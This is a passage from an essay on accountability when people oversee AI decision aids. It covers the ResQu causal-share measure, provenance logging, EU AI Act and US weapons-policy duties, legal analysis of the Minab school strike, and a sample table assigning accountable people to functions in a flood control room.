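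However, the conditions are too abstract to settle hard cases. They do not specify whose reasons count when the coordinator, the supplier and the residents disagree, or how responsive a system has to be. An organisation could also satisfy the tracing condition on paper by training somebody and naming them as responsible while giving them no power, which would build a crumple zone into the design. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) try to prevent this in *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* by requiring that people's responsibility match their ability and authority to control the system. This is an improvement, but it still gives no threshold. Designers can use these conditions as questions in a review, but would struggle to certify that a system meets them.

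### Measuring a person's causal share

One part of the problem can be measured. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, estimate how much a person contributes to what a human-agent team does. They compare the uncertainty about the final action before and after an observer learns the agent's output:

person's causal share = uncertainty left once the agent's output is known / total uncertainty

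If the agent's output completely predicts the action, the person's share is zero. If it is no help in predicting the action, the share is one. They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. For a set of possible actions with probabilities *p*, it is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Suppose the agent recommends "send" half the time and "wait" half the time, and the coordinator follows both kinds of recommendation 95 per cent of the time. She then also sends a boat half the time, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Once an observer knows the recommendation, the uncertainty left is

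−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

Her causal share is therefore 0.29/1 = 0.29. The share falls quickly as she follows the agent more often.

| How often she follows the agent | Her causal share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 |

The table holds only when the agent's recommendations are evenly split. Suppose the agent recommends evacuation in one case in 100, and the coordinator accepts half of those recommendations and all the others. She agrees with the agent 99.5 per cent of the time, but her share is 0.22 because she rejects half of the recommended evacuations. If the recommendations were evenly split, the same rate of agreement would give her a share of only 0.05.

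Douer and Meyer (2021) tested the model in *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. In two laboratory experiments, people classified items with help from systems of differing quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with people's actual share of responsibility and with how responsible they felt, except when people were bad at the task and had a much better system. These people overruled the system too often and took a larger share of responsibility than was good for their results. Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that the person will contribute meaningfully.

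The measure shows how unpredictable a person's choices are, not whether they are right. A coordinator who ignores the agent and tosses a coin has a share of one, while one who always does the opposite of what the agent recommends has a share of zero. In the Swedish ambulance trial, dispatchers followed 80.9 per cent of the tool's recommendations. If every choice had been between two equally likely patients, their share would have been about 0.70, yet when they departed from the recommendations they chose worse on average. Managers should therefore not set staff a target share.

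A low share need not excuse anyone either. Two coordinators may each follow the agent 99.9 per cent of the time and have the same share of 0.01. If one checks every proposal and finds that the agent is nearly always right, while the other stopped reading them a month ago, the second deserves more blame when a bad proposal gets through, because she made her own contribution small. The share is also an average over many decisions, so it does not show whether the coordinator could have stopped a particular fatal decision, perhaps because the closed road was on the map in front of her.

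In other cases the share is low because managers gave the coordinator only five seconds for each proposal. The managers may then deserve most of the blame, even though they took no part in the decision and the formula gives them no share of it. An organisation can use the measure as a warning. If its procedures give a person full authority over a decision but her measured share is only 0.01, the organisation should find out which of these explanations is true before something goes wrong.

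### What the record must hold

An inquiry can tell a careful coordinator from a careless one only if somebody kept the evidence. Ramchurn and colleagues built the provenance record in HAC-ER, the prototype disaster response system, on a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. The standard describes a history as linked entries of three kinds: things, such as a report or a plan; the activities that produced or changed them; and the people or programs that carried out those activities.

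For example, a resident's report of a fire might create a hot spot on the map, the hot spot might lead to a drone search, and the search might lead to a task for a crew. After a mistake, an investigator can follow the links backwards from the crew to the resident. During the operation, a provenance agent in HAC-ER also monitors the record and alerts people when the information they are working from has changed. If a crew finds that there was no fire, the system can follow the links forwards to other plans that relied on the same report.

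A poor record can make blame less fair. If a log shows only "approved, 10:04" and the coordinator's name, readers will likely blame her. A usable log also records the circumstances in which she gave the approval.

| What the log holds | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The source of each fact and the time somebody observed it | An up-to-date screen may display old facts |
| Each change, with the person or agent that made it and the agent's version | It shows where a fact disappeared, and whether an update played a part |
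| What appeared on each screen, and when | People can act only on what they could see |
| What each person opened, for how long, and how many items were waiting | It separates a check from a click, and a careless reviewer from an overloaded one |
| Each warning, who dismissed it and why | An ignored warning may be evidence that somebody knew of the risk |
| Who held each function, and every change of holder | It would show when the Mill Lane reader moved to the phones |
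| The order somebody gave, and what happened next | It connects the decision to the harm |

The software should save most of this automatically and use one clock for all timestamps. Team members should not be able to edit the record, and someone outside the team must be able to read it. *Mistakes in War* (2024) lists incomplete or inaccurate strike logs among the faults of investigations into civilian casualties. It also lists units investigating themselves, which better logs would not correct.

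A drawback of detailed logs is that they record every pause and slip by people doing stressful work. Staff who expect managers to use the logs for routine discipline may keep messages open on the screen just to look careful. The organisation could limit who can see logs of individual behaviour and use them mainly after incidents and in agreed samples.

### Rules for emergency triage

Under the EU's AI Act, software is high-risk if it evaluates or classifies emergency calls, or sets priorities for dispatching police, firefighters or medical help. A cardiac arrest alert like the one tested in Copenhagen would qualify, and so would the flood-room agent if it ranked calls for help. The duties for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

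The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Provider | Deployer, such as a dispatch centre |
|---|---|
| Manage risks and check the quality of the training data | Follow the instructions for use |
| Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Explain the system's accuracy and limits | Assess the effects on people's rights before first use, if it is a public body |
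| Design it so that people can oversee, override and stop it | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it |
| Report serious incidents to the authorities | Monitor the system and report serious incidents |

The Act names automation bias and requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it. Unusually, it also requires that overseers have authority and support as well as a title, which helps prevent crumple zones. But it does not limit how many recommendations one person may oversee, so a centre could train its reviewers well and still give them 29 seconds per recommendation. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, because a lawsuit or an inquest may begin later.

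The Act treats an organisation as the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system that was not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk. A control room that adopts an office chatbot to rank emergency calls could therefore have to meet duties written for software developers.

Compensation is a separate matter. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a person injured by defective software can claim from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The rules cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant still has to show a defect and a link to the harm, but courts can order the company to disclose evidence, which makes the logs important. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

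### Rules for weapons and targeting

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some defences against sudden missile attacks from that review if a person supervises them, and this exemption appears to cover Patriot.

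The directive covers weapons that select and attack targets. It mostly does not cover software such as Maven, which helps people choose targets for other weapons. This is a serious omission, because people can approve a machine's recommendation so quickly that they add little judgement of their own.

The law of armed conflict applies whatever software a military uses. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not joined the protocol, but according to Just Security, it is also bound by this duty under customary law. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available, so the Minab planners had to do far more to verify their target than a Patriot crew would.

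Under US doctrine, as Just Security describes it, the Defense Intelligence Agency supplies information about a target, and Central Command's targeting officers, its military lawyers and the commander who approves the strike share the duty of verifying it. But a lawyer who reviewed the Minab target using the old classification would have found nothing wrong.

Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that when a military uses AI to support targeting, its duty to verify must extend to the accuracy and reliability of the AI. This seems right, but an accuracy test would also need to cover the records the software uses. A program could pass every test of how well it ranks targets and still put a school near the top of the list because an old database lists it as a base.

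### Legal judgments on Minab

The strike raises two legal questions that are easy to confuse: whether the United States broke the law of armed conflict, and whether anyone committed a war crime. According to a March 2026 analysis in Just Security, hitting a school was on its face a breach of the duty to attack only military targets, although US doctrine allows for a reasonable belief held in good faith. Failing to take feasible steps to verify the target would be a separate breach.

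A war crime also depends on the attacker's state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally attack civilian objects. On the facts known in March, Just Security thought a mistake based on an old record fell well short of intent, since nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known the building was a school. Akshaya Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argued that an attack may still be criminal if it was reckless, meaning that the attacker knowingly took an unjustified risk. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness.

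In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes, Tehran crackdown crimes* (2026), the mission found that the United States had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site but did not verify it sufficiently. The mission considered this worse than negligence because US forces had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had gone ahead. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

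AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission considered the school building the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The experts interviewed 73 people about events in Iran and used satellite images, photographs and videos. The US government had not answered their requests for information. Their report is not binding, but international courts could eventually use it. They urged the United States to pay reparations and, as Global Issues reports, called for independent investigations to hold those responsible to account.

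Lawyers have criticised the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) treats it as beyond doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict, but finds the mission's analysis unconvincing. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. The mission called the attack "indiscriminate", which usually describes an attack that is not aimed at a specific military target. But it also concluded that the missiles were aimed at this particular building, so it needed to explain why it chose that label rather than calling the strike an attack on a civilian object.

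The later reports of bypassed warnings make the finding of recklessness more plausible than it would have been in March, although outsiders do not know whether there was a warning about Minab or, if so, who saw it. "Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

The mission's finding is about a state, and convicting an individual would be harder because of how the work was divided. The analyst apparently knew about the school but did not order the strike. Some commanders knew that much of the intelligence was old but may not have known about the school, and the final reviewers may have known neither. The organisation as a whole had the knowledge it needed, but perhaps no single person knew enough to be guilty of a crime. *Mistakes in War* lists legal responsibility for recklessness among possible US reforms. That might help where someone ignored a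 clear risk, but not where each person saw only a harmless-looking part of it.

Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this law is ill suited to giving the public quick clarity after an attack kills civilians. That is a good reason to keep the duty to explain separate from the question of guilt. After the Iran school strike, the Pentagon could have described what went wrong without conceding a crime. Members of Congress demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, EconoTimes relayed a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections.

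### Political promises of human control

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions, and describes a debate over whether existing law is sufficient. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told the commission human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI helps to make. The evidence on hurried reviewers and automation bias supports this concern.

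The US and Chinese governments have also made statements about human control. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that agreement in a written statement after the talks.

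Even a written promise to keep a human involved in each decision would leave the most important terms undefined. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation every 29 seconds would satisfy that promise. For it to protect anyone, the two governments would have to specify what the officer must check and how much time she has, and find a way to verify each other's compliance.

### An accountability table

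A team can settle much of the question of who answers for what before an emergency by writing down one accountable person for each function. Several people and agents may perform a function, but if three people answer for it, each may assume that another is watching. The team should also record what the accountable person can stop and what information they receive, because someone without that authority and information can be blamed for a failure but is poorly placed to prevent it.

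The names in the table have to change with the shift. In the flood room, anyone who moves a colleague to other work would first have to enter a replacement. If nobody were available, the function would pass to the head of the room, who would have to perform it, reassign it or stop the work that depends on it. That rule would have exposed the gap at Mill Lane as soon as it opened.

The people in this sample are invented.

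| Function | Who performs it | Who answers for it | What that person can do | What that person must see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort messages by urgency | Agent | Amina Yusuf, night coordinator | Change the rules or switch sorting off | Samples of hidden messages, and any feed that has stopped |
| Read the hidden messages | Second reader | Tom Hale, deputy coordinator | Restore a message; refuse to release the reader | The number still unread |
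| Close roads | Police liaison officer | Priya Nair, police liaison officer | Close or reopen a road | Current crew routes |
| Choose and send crews | Agent proposes; coordinator approves | Amina Yusuf, night coordinator | Reject a proposal; slow the agent down | Closed roads, crews' hours and the number of proposals waiting |
| Move pumps | Agent acts, then reports | Luis Ortega, equipment officer | Recall a pump or require approval | Every move, and the pumps left in store |
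| Order an evacuation | Head of the room | Ruth Keller, head of the control room | Give, delay or cancel the order | The original reports behind the forecast |
| Permit a new use of an agent | Senior person on duty | Ruth Keller, head of the control room | Allow the use for one incident or end it | The log of new uses |
| Update and retest the agent | Supplier and technical staff | Owen Pryce, systems manager | Refuse an update or restore the old version | Results of tests with the room's own staff |
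| Keep the provenance record | Software | Helen Marsh, records officer outside the control room | Preserve logs after an incident and give them to investigators | Gaps in the record and attempts to change it |
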